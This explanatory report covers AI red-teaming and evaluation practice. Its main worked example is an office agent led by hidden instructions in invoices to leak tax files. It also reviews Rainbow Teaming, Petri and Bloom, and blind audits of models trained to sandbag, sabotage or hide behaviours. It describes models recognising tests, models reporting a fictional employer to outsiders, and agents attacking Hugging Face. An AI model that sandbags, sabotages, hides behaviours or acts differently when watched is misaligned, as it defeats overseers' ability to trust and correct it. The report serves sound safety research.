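The red team has to set its level of effort beforehand, including the number of attempts, the testers' hours and the tools. Otherwise the testers may stop after a few failed attacks and report that the system is safe. Models can respond differently to the same input, so a single attempt is a poor test. If a deceptive invoice works on the agent one time in ten, the chance that it works at least once is 41% in five independent runs and 88% in 20. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent it each prompt 50 times.

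Published figures on red-teaming effort are hard to compare. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft used more than 20 specialists to explore GPT-4 and more than 50 to test Bing Chat in weekly rounds. The Forum also says 41 outside experts tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, though OpenAI has elsewhere said 50 or more. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023, or about six hours a week. Anthropic also taught the experts how to get past the model's refusals so they could spend more of that time testing its knowledge of biology.

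OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra counts attacks rather than hours, such as the 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan tried. Readers can't tell from this count how long testers spent on each attack, and they can tell little about the number of attempts from a total such as 150 hours. Developers should publish both the number of attacks and the hours spent, along with testers' tools and access.

For entry 3, the office agent's red team plans to test 20 invoices, running each five times with the monitor off and five times with it on, for 100 runs in each condition. It adds 20 more runs for any invoice that succeeds.

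### Testing and recording

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide has testers try individual prompts before they attack the whole system. Following this order, the office agent's testers try their invoices on the model alone, keep the 20 that seem most likely to work, and send those to the complete agent. One tester writes the invoices and sends the first few by hand, and an engineer automates the repeats.

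Ahmad and colleagues ask red teamers to record the prompt, the response, the kind of harm, and a risk rating with the reasons for it. They expect records to become more complicated as systems use more tools. For the office agent, a useful record also contains the model and monitor versions, the files the agent opened, every action it proposed, the monitor's decision and the state of the mailboxes afterwards. Without a record of the monitor's decision, the engineer couldn't tell whether the monitor had approved a message or never seen it.

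The agent forwards the tax file in 24 of the 100 runs with the monitor off and in 9 of the 100 with it on, so the monitor stops a little over 60% of these attempts. For the stolen tax return, the assessors had earlier estimated a 2% chance (0.1 × 0.2) that the agent obeys and the monitor allows the message. If the 9% test result also applied to that theft, its estimated probability would rise from about 1 in 670 to about 1 in 150. The higher estimate may be too pessimistic for an ordinary thief, because the testers chose their best 20 invoices.

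Three invoices account for all nine leaks, succeeding in 60% of their 15 combined runs. The average doesn't show this concentration, which matters because an attacker who discovered one of these invoices would keep using it.

### Grading severity and reproducing the result

Testers should record severity and success rate in separate columns. The person who found the fault shouldn't be the only one to grade it, because they may be attached to their discovery.

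Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models can grade simple cases, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields. An accountant, for example, should therefore judge how damaging a leaked tax file would be.

Some findings are hard to judge because the organisation has no policy on them. For example, the agent might forward a client's file to an employee who is covering for a sick colleague but doesn't yet have permission to open it. The firm may never have decided whether this is allowed. Ahmad and colleagues say that the developer must then either write a new policy or change the behaviour it wants from the model.

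The scribe should log even low-severity findings, because they can matter later. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives the example of a system that exposes its internal workings, which does no immediate damage but may help someone plan a better attack.

Next, a second tester tries to reproduce the fault on a fresh copy of the system, using only the written record. For entry 3, the second tester sends each of the three successful invoices 20 times and gets 33 leaks in 60 runs (55%), close to the first result. If there had been no leaks, the team would have looked for a difference between the two copies before dismissing the fault.

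### Reporting, fixing and retesting

The red team should report urgent faults right away instead of holding them for the final report. For other findings, the Japan AI Safety Institute's process has the people affected review a draft before the team completes the report and the developer plans improvements. The report should include failed attempts so that readers know what the red team covered. The text of successful attacks belongs in a separate file with restricted access.

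A flaw found in one company's model may also exist in other companies' models. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same one. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

At Microsoft, the red team finds faults and the product teams fix them. They may repeat this several times, in what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, because a fix can fail or introduce a new risk. Many weaknesses in AI models have no known complete fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted text could produce any output, so the office agent's developer should put the main protection outside the model.

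The hazard log includes a proposal that an employee approve any internal message with a client file. The engineer builds this into the mail software, where the agent can't bypass it. In the retest, the software holds every such message. But when the testers mix ten improper messages into a normal afternoon's drafts, the accountants reviewing them approve two.

The engineer then changes the agent so that it sends colleagues a link to a file instead of a copy. A colleague without permission can't open the link. The testers write 20 new invoices, because the fix might work only for the old ones. In 100 runs, nobody receives a forbidden file, but twice the agent copies figures from one into its message.

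For the third round, the mail software also blocks messages that quote a client file to someone without access to it. The testers find no leaks in another 100 runs. This is encouraging, but if the runs are independent, a true leak rate of 1% would still produce no leaks 37% of the time, and a rate of 3% would do so about 5% of the time. The scribe records the hazard as reduced and adds the date, the versions and the number of runs.

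The developer keeps the invoices as an automated test for future versions. OpenAI built a similar test for its image generator DALL-E 3. It had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the red team's examples, then automatically checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but people should still try new attacks after major changes.

### How the published procedures compare

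| Procedure | Basis | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | OpenAI's work with outside testers since 2022 | Choosing access, writing instructions and recording findings |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | More than 80 Microsoft operations on over 100 products | Choosing what to test, and repeating tests after fixes |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Japanese and international studies, and a trial on a language model system that looks up documents | Planning, notice to others and follow-up, in 15 steps |
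| Sinha and colleagues | Established practice in computer security | Rules of engagement and disclosure |

For a team starting from nothing, the Japanese guide is the best basis for the overall plan because it covers budgets, environments and responsibilities in the most detail. These procedures come from experience and existing practice, and no experiment appears to have compared how many faults teams find with each.

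Official American guidance is less settled. A 2023 executive order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop guidelines for AI red teaming, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Majumdar and colleagues note that NIST's older security catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, includes red-team exercises that imitate attempts to break into an organisation's systems. These exercises help with testing the office agent's network, but they were not designed to test for harmful answers. Participants in a CSET workshop in December 2024 agreed that AI red teaming had no established best practices, and CSET wanted NIST to collect and publish them.

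ISO/IEC is preparing a technical specification on AI red teaming, TS 42119-7, which it registered as a new project in April 2025. It will cover planning, attack routes, execution and reporting for all types of AI system, but it does not appear to have been published yet. ISO/IEC (2025) has published a companion overview of AI testing, TS 42119-2. Singapore has proposed another part of the series, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*.

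### Testing the model or the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues object that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in the model and neglects the software, people and organisation around it. They want red teams to work at every stage from the first idea to the system's retirement. A team would start by asking whether the problem needs AI, and at retirement it would check what happens to stored data and to people who still depend on the system. Feffer and Sinha (2024) similarly warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater".

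Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers look for the weakest part of a system, which may not be the model. In one of Microsoft's operations, the fault was in an outdated video-processing component.

One practical reason to test a model separately is that testers have limited time, as CSET accepts. Another is that a result for one model can help every customer who uses it, whereas a full test of one accountancy firm applies mainly to that firm. Sinha and colleagues report a further argument, that AI differs so much from other software that applying the rules of computer security could hold back a young field. They reply that attackers do not distinguish between AI and other software. Majumdar and colleagues admit that security methods may not transfer fully to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run.

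As with hazard analysis, the developer of the office agent needs to examine both the model and the deployed system. Testing the model alone would have shown that it follows hidden instructions, but not that accountants approve improper messages when they are busy. A hazard identification session is a better place to consider whether to use AI at all, or how to retire it, because a red team with two weeks and a working system can add little on those questions.

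## Testing for hazards nobody has listed

The red team started each test of the office agent from an entry in the hazard log, so the tests could show only whether that entry was right. In open-ended red teaming, testers look for harms that aren't in the log.

### Exploration by people

The organiser can reserve part of the testing time for free exploration, perhaps one day in five, and should fix that share before testing begins. Otherwise the testers will probably spend all their time on the log, because each entry has an owner waiting for an answer. During the reserved time, testers work without a set target, using the test copy of the agent and writing down anything unexpected, whether or not it seems harmful.

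People with no target can drift into aimless chat, so it helps to give each tester a role. A brief such as "make the agent leak a tax file" names the harm. A brief by role supplies a person's aims and leaves the harm open:

| Role | What this person wants |
|---|---|
| Trainee in the first week | To hide that they don't understand the task |
| Employee about to leave | To finish quickly and take useful work along |
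| Temp covering for a sick colleague | To clear the backlog without asking anyone |
| Client disputing a bill | To get the firm to admit a mistake |
| Partner on the way to a meeting | An answer in two minutes, without the details |

Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 exercise that told participants whom to play and what harm to plan. Researchers at the American institute RAND played hostile groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model of that time made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would have found other ways to do massive harm with a model. The exercise couldn't test this because the organisers had already specified a biological attack.

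Some harms become visible only when someone compares many transcripts. Suppose a reader goes through 50 payment reminders and notices that the office agent threatened small clients with legal action after two weeks but gave large clients two months. Each reminder was accurate, went to the right person and had an employee's approval, so the monitor did not block it. Unfair treatment is also not one of the four losses on the scope sheet. The reader reports the pattern, and the session team decides whether to add it as a fifth.

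At least one reader, like the security testers, should start without having seen the hazard log. The readers need a random sample of transcripts as well as the strangest ones, because none of the 50 reminders looks strange by itself. These arrangements are untested suggestions, so the organiser should record which of them uncovered each new hazard.

### Programs that search for variety

A program that keeps only its most successful attacks tends to end up with many versions of the same one. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search that rewards attacks for being different as well as successful. It adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall.

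The program stores attack prompts in a grid. In the main experiment, one side of the grid had ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning, and the other had ten styles of attack, such as role play. That made 100 cells with one prompt in each. Every round has four steps:

1. The program picks a prompt at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
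3. The target model answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt with the more unsafe answer takes the place.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from two small Llama models, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates describe the best prompts the search found, so they don't measure how often an ordinary attack works. The search did better when it reused ideas from other cells than when it wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cell.

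People chose the grid's ten risk categories, and the search can't add more, so a harm outside all ten had no cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) adds that keeping only one prompt per cell limits variety. A team looking for unlisted harms could label the grid with situations instead. For the office agent, eight functions and five roles would make 40 cells, and the judge would pick the answer that a reviewer would least expect. This might work less well than the original search because "unexpected" is harder to judge than "unsafe".

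### Auditing agents

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that tests a model in long simulated conversations. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the surroundings. Another, the judge, assesses the transcripts. The work goes as follows:

1. A researcher writes seed instructions, which describe a scenario and the tools that the target will seem to have.
2. The auditor talks to the target and makes up the tools' replies. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
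3. The judge first extracts the important passages, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions. Some are specific, such as deceiving the user, and others are general, such as "needs attention".
4. The researcher reads the highest-scoring transcripts and revises the seeds.

The general dimensions matter most for unlisted hazards because they let the judge flag behaviour that has no name yet. The researcher then has to find out what caused it. When Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, some models with a job at a fictional company reported its wrongdoing to outsiders. When the researchers changed the scenario one detail at a time, some models still reported the company even when it was only pouring clean water into the ocean, which the documents described as safe. The models were therefore responding partly to the story's structure and not just to actual harm.

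Petri still depends on human ideas. Anthropic found that the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying existing ones. Newer models may be more inventive, but a team that writes seed instructions only from its hazard log will mostly test for hazards similar to those already listed. Seed instructions based on roles would lead the auditor to test situations less like those in the log.

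Once a team has found a strange behaviour, it needs to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this. The researcher supplies a description of one behaviour, with example transcripts if there are any. A model works out what to look for, writes many scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, and plays them through with the target model. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues tried Bloom on ten models they had instructed to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine from the ordinary version. The tenth had been instructed to promote itself, but the ordinary version promoted itself about as often.

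Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds on subjects such as collusion between AI agents, bringing the total to 181. For the third version, Anthropic combined Petri with Bloom and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes the tool as a collaboration with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute.

*ANCHOR* (2026) extends this work to autonomous agents and deliberate misuse, using scenarios based on real cases and an auditor that plays a malicious user. According to *ANCHOR*, earlier auditors often refused this role or played it badly, which made the tested models look safer than they were.

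### Blind auditing exercises

Researchers can test these methods by planting a flaw in a model and asking people or programs to find it, without telling them what it is or which models have it. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025, and later exercises have built on it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other three were harmless decoys, which the earlier exercise had lacked. A second team had to tell the two kinds apart. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that mixed two harmless models with three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its own work, but not to hide the sabotage. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden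 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to admit it.

| Exercise | Who searched | Access | Effort | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, phase 1 | One team of 3 or 4 people | Prompts, transcripts and the models' internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase 2 | The same team | Further training of the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |
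| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher using Petri | About 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, with scores | 2 hours | 5 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, program alone | Petri | The same transcripts | No human reading | 1 of 3 saboteurs exposed |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic | An AI agent | Ordinary chat | 16 runs per model | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | The same agent | Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied prompts | 16 runs per model | 58.0% of runs |

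In the first phase, Taylor and colleagues' second team missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. It therefore classified one model in five correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have averaged 2.5. Further training was better at fixing underperformance than at detecting it. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored the full ability of both underperforming models, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. The exercise was deliberately hard because the first team was trying to fool the second, and one team's results can't establish a general detection rate.

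Treutlein and colleagues' exercise shows the value of reading transcripts. Petri's summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence on the other two was missed among thousands of transcripts because even the harmless models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including scores for bizarre behaviour. But this researcher does the same job in Anthropic's real audits and knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, a clue that someone searching for an unlisted hazard wouldn't have.

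AuditBench comes closer to a search for unlisted hazards, because the agent was told only that each model had some hidden behaviour. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The agent was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so an agent built on a stronger model might do better.

Giving the agent Petri's transcripts lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Petri's default seeds were mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage. The effect varied by behaviour. The agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 without them, but it recognised a behaviour related to animal welfare in 37 runs with them and 60 without. A team should therefore use more than one kind of search, even if one has a better average success rate.

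### How much a clean test proves

The office agent's red team ended with 100 clean runs, which don't rule out a leak rate of about 3%. If each run has the same independent chance *p* of a leak, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the largest value for which this chance is at least 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, or about 1% after 300 clean runs.

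A bound of 1% allows many failures once people use the system every day. If each of the firm's 200 employees has the agent take 20 actions a day for 250 working days, the agent takes a million actions a year, and a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. The developer would need three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one in a million, and that rate would still allow about 1,000 failures a year across 1,000 such firms.

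The bound covers only failures that someone recognises, so the unfair payment reminders would have counted as 50 clean runs. The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use, but the red team's 100 runs were all attacks with hidden instructions.

### Forecasting rare failures

A tester who runs each prompt once learns only whether it failed that time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Their method has four steps:

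1. Choose a behaviour and collect test prompts like those that people will send after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt, either by running it many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest *p* and convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to see one as risky, then extend the line to the number expected after release.

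A straight line means that −ln *p* for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third. The first two rows represent test results, and the others represent forecasts.

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
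| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they forecast whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

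Many prompts can also pose a substantial risk together even when each one poses very little. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. Using 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

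These forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test sample, and nobody checked them against the billions of requests that a popular model receives. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, although attackers adapt. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method usually overestimates the risk, which is the safer error, but can underestimate it when the test prompts miss a rare kind of failure, as an unlisted hazard is likely to be. The method also only counts behaviours that someone has already named, so it can't discover new ones.

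Other researchers are trying to estimate how likely rare behaviour is without relying on a trend. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) found that, in small models, searching for inputs that cause the rare output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal scores. Both methods were better than plain sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue that safety tests focus on finding harmful inputs and neglect the chance that a harmless-looking input will produce a harmful output.

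### Judges with shared blind spots

Automated searches produce more transcripts than people can read, so a model judges them, and the results depend on which model is used. Anthropic compared five models as judges for Petri and found signs that GPT-5 favoured its own family. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs.

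An AI judge can agree well with people and still miss the same hazards they do. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and the scores from Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs. That is a good result, but only for behaviours the researchers had already named. Some of the larger disagreements involved transcripts full of technical jargon, where a subject expert would be most useful.

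Related models tend to share errors, so the office agent's developer should use judge models from at least two companies, preferably none of them built on the agent's model. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that every judge scored as harmless.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, one saboteur's written reasoning included the question of whether a request was real or a test. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to behave well during tests, and they warn that their audit might miss a model that did.

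Some clues that a scenario is a test come from the task itself, such as giving the model unusual authority, and testers often can't remove these without changing what they are testing. Others come from careless staging, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tools that return contradictory results. In the second version of Petri, Anthropic tried to reduce these staging errors by rewriting the seed instructions with more concrete detail and using a separate classifier that made the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages before the target saw them.

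The new seeds reduced how often Claude models recognised a test by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so a 47.3% reduction would take a model from recognising the test in 20% of transcripts to about 10.5%. Gemini 3 Pro recognised tests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but much less often than recent Claude models.

The researchers counted only cases in which a model wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic expected greater realism to also reduce cases in which a model recognised a test without saying so, but had no firm evidence of how much. The more realistic scenarios also surrounded opportunities to misbehave with ordinary material, and some models missed them. A fall in misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model behaved well or that it never noticed the opportunity.

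Dish, an add-on to the third version of Petri, tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. The office agent's developer can do the same by testing the complete product on ordinary accounting tasks. During the pilot, people should also read a sample of real transcripts, with the firm's permission and under its confidentiality rules, and compare the agent's behaviour in them with its behaviour in the tests.

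## Making evaluators independent

The developer of the office agent chose the red team, paid it and gave it two weeks. If the testers had found something embarrassing, the developer could have kept the report private and hired someone else next time. An independent evaluator has access, pay, scope and a right to publish that do not depend on whether the results please the developer. An outside firm can easily fail to meet this definition, because its contract may leave it no freer than the developer's own staff.

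*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared AI audits with audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concluded that audits are unlikely to hold developers to account unless someone also designs the institutions around them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) similarly treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement rather than of the evaluator alone.

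### Six parts to check

An outsider who can read the contract can check six things:

- Selection: who chooses the organisation and the individual testers?
- Payment: who pays, and could the result affect the amount or the next contract?
- Scope: who decides which risks and systems to test?
- Access and time: what can the testers see, and for how many days?
- Publication: who can delay, cut or stop the report?
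- Dismissal: who can remove the testers, or the employees who talk to them?

The table scores three common arrangements. A score of 0 means the developer decides alone, 1 means its power is limited, and 2 means the evaluator or another outside body decides. For access, 0 means the evaluator tests a finished product as any customer could, and 2 means it sees what the developer's own researchers see. The scores are rough judgements about typical terms.

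| Part | Internal red team | Contractor chosen by the developer | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0: managers hire the testers | 0: the developer picks the firm | 2: the institute hires its own staff |
| Payment | 0: salary, and often shares in the company | 1: a fee that doesn't depend on the result, but the firm may want more work | 2: public money |
| Scope | 0: managers can change it | 1: the contract sets it, but the firm may use its own methods | 1: the institute and the developer agree on it |
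| Access and time | 2: internal systems all year | 1: selected models for days or weeks | 1: selected models for days or weeks |
| Publication | 0: the company decides | 0: the developer must approve the text | 1: the institute publishes, but leaves out confidential material |
| Dismissal | 0: the company can fire the testers | 1: the developer can decline to renew | 1: the developer can withdraw voluntary access |

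The contractor's scores mostly follow the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. Assessors must get written approval before they publish. The contract extracts also make the agreement's terms confidential. If OpenAI had not published the extracts, readers of an assessor's report could not normally have checked the assessor's independence.

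Government institutes are largely independent of developers in how they are selected and paid, but they depend on developers for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. An institute may also depend on another government for access. Kenya got access through a joint test of AI agents, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no public record of how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

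Adding up the scores would let a high score offset a low one, which is also the flaw in the risk priority number. For example, an internal team's full access can't make up for a ban on publishing what it finds.

### Evidence that selection, payment and access matter

The best evidence on how to select and pay evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

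The researchers changed several rules at once, so it's unclear from the experiment how much of the improvement came from payment. Biased evaluations could also be harder to detect in AI, because a judgement about an AI system's risk often can't be rechecked against a true value the way an emissions reading can.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. The paper argues that the firm overlooked signs of fraud to keep Enron as a client. An AI evaluator could face the same pressure if it also sells safety software or advice to the developer.

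Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors miss too much when they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Auditors with access to the model's internal workings can make stronger attacks and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They can also decide where to look if they have documents about its training, data and earlier tests. The sandbagging exercise supports this argument, because further training brought out the models' hidden abilities.

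*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing outputs as the minimum for any audit because it gives evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets. Outputs may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot insults its users, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model hides its abilities needs more.

### How much time outsiders have had

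The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3 before its planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had all tested o3. Readers can therefore learn little about a test from a list of testers unless they also know how long the testers had.

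In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that worked across many harmful requests, in only six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

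After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and eventually had six. If the three had spent eight hours a day for six days only reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers.

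### Developers' reasons for limits

Developers worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets. The main difficulty, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, is that details of a model's training may be both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging its risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models partly because evaluators may also work for other companies.

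A report that includes a working jailbreak or a dangerous laboratory method could also help criminals, and every extra person with access to an unreleased model is another target for thieves. Few outsiders have the computing facilities that some tests need. When OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it, it asked outside assessors to review the methods instead of repeating the experiments. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

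OpenAI also wants to approve publications so that it can check their accuracy, but approval also lets the developer block accurate findings that are unwelcome. A right to comment before publication would be enough for checking accuracy.

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". But the developer decides when an assessment is appropriate, so it can avoid one for the claims it is least sure of.

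### Secure access, legal protection, pooled funds and rotation

A developer can address much of the worry about leaks by having evaluators work in its offices on its computers, under confidentiality agreements, without taking copies of the model away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as senior employees who do similar work, and agreeing on this before the review starts so that the developer can't restrict access after a worrying discovery.

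Testers who have no contract with a company need legal protection, because the company could sue them or close their accounts for breaking its terms of use. Speakers at a workshop on 28 October 2024 called for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). The promise has to define good faith, for example by requiring testers to use their own accounts, avoid other people's data and report dangerous flaws privately first.

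Employees who help evaluators need protection too. In October 2026, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and a contract that protects only the evaluator would not prevent that.

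With pooled funding, AI developers don't pay their evaluators directly. Koivula and Tlaie model this on TÜV, the German inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businesspeople founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Each AI developer could pay into a fund according to its size, and the fund could assign evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. If the largest contributors controlled the fund's board, they would again be choosing their own evaluators.

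A simpler rule would limit the share of income an evaluator may earn from one client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that thresholds of 10% or 15% may be too low for an industry with so few companies. An evaluator paid equally by its clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, but only six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. The paper also recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs.

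Rotating evaluators limits the friendships and habits that make people less critical, but each replacement has to learn the company's systems. If that takes two months, an evaluator who stays six months spends a third of that time learning, compared with a twelfth for one who stays two years. Replacing one or two members at a time keeps the team from losing all its knowledge at once. Barring evaluators from taking a job with the developer for a year after they finish would reduce the temptation to write a lenient report.

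### Laws, codes and standards

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own tests. They are excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception depends on what "qualified" means. The European Commission's AI Office has published the results of a workshop on this question as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

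Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A fixed yearly date prevents a developer from commissioning an audit only when it expects a good result. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. If developers can choose among approved bodies, the bodies may compete by being lenient, so the state would also need to check their work.

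In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). No uniform rules govern that work, so each company can negotiate its own terms.

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a network that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, refuse payment that depends on their findings, and have no other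 significant business with the developer.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. In his reading, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules are weak on family ties and on donors who own stakes in AI companies. He also points out that an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. A disclosure rule can do little about this, because there is no payment or shareholding to disclose. Multi-year access that the developer can't cancel would address the problem more directly.

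### The pledges of September 2026 and what followed

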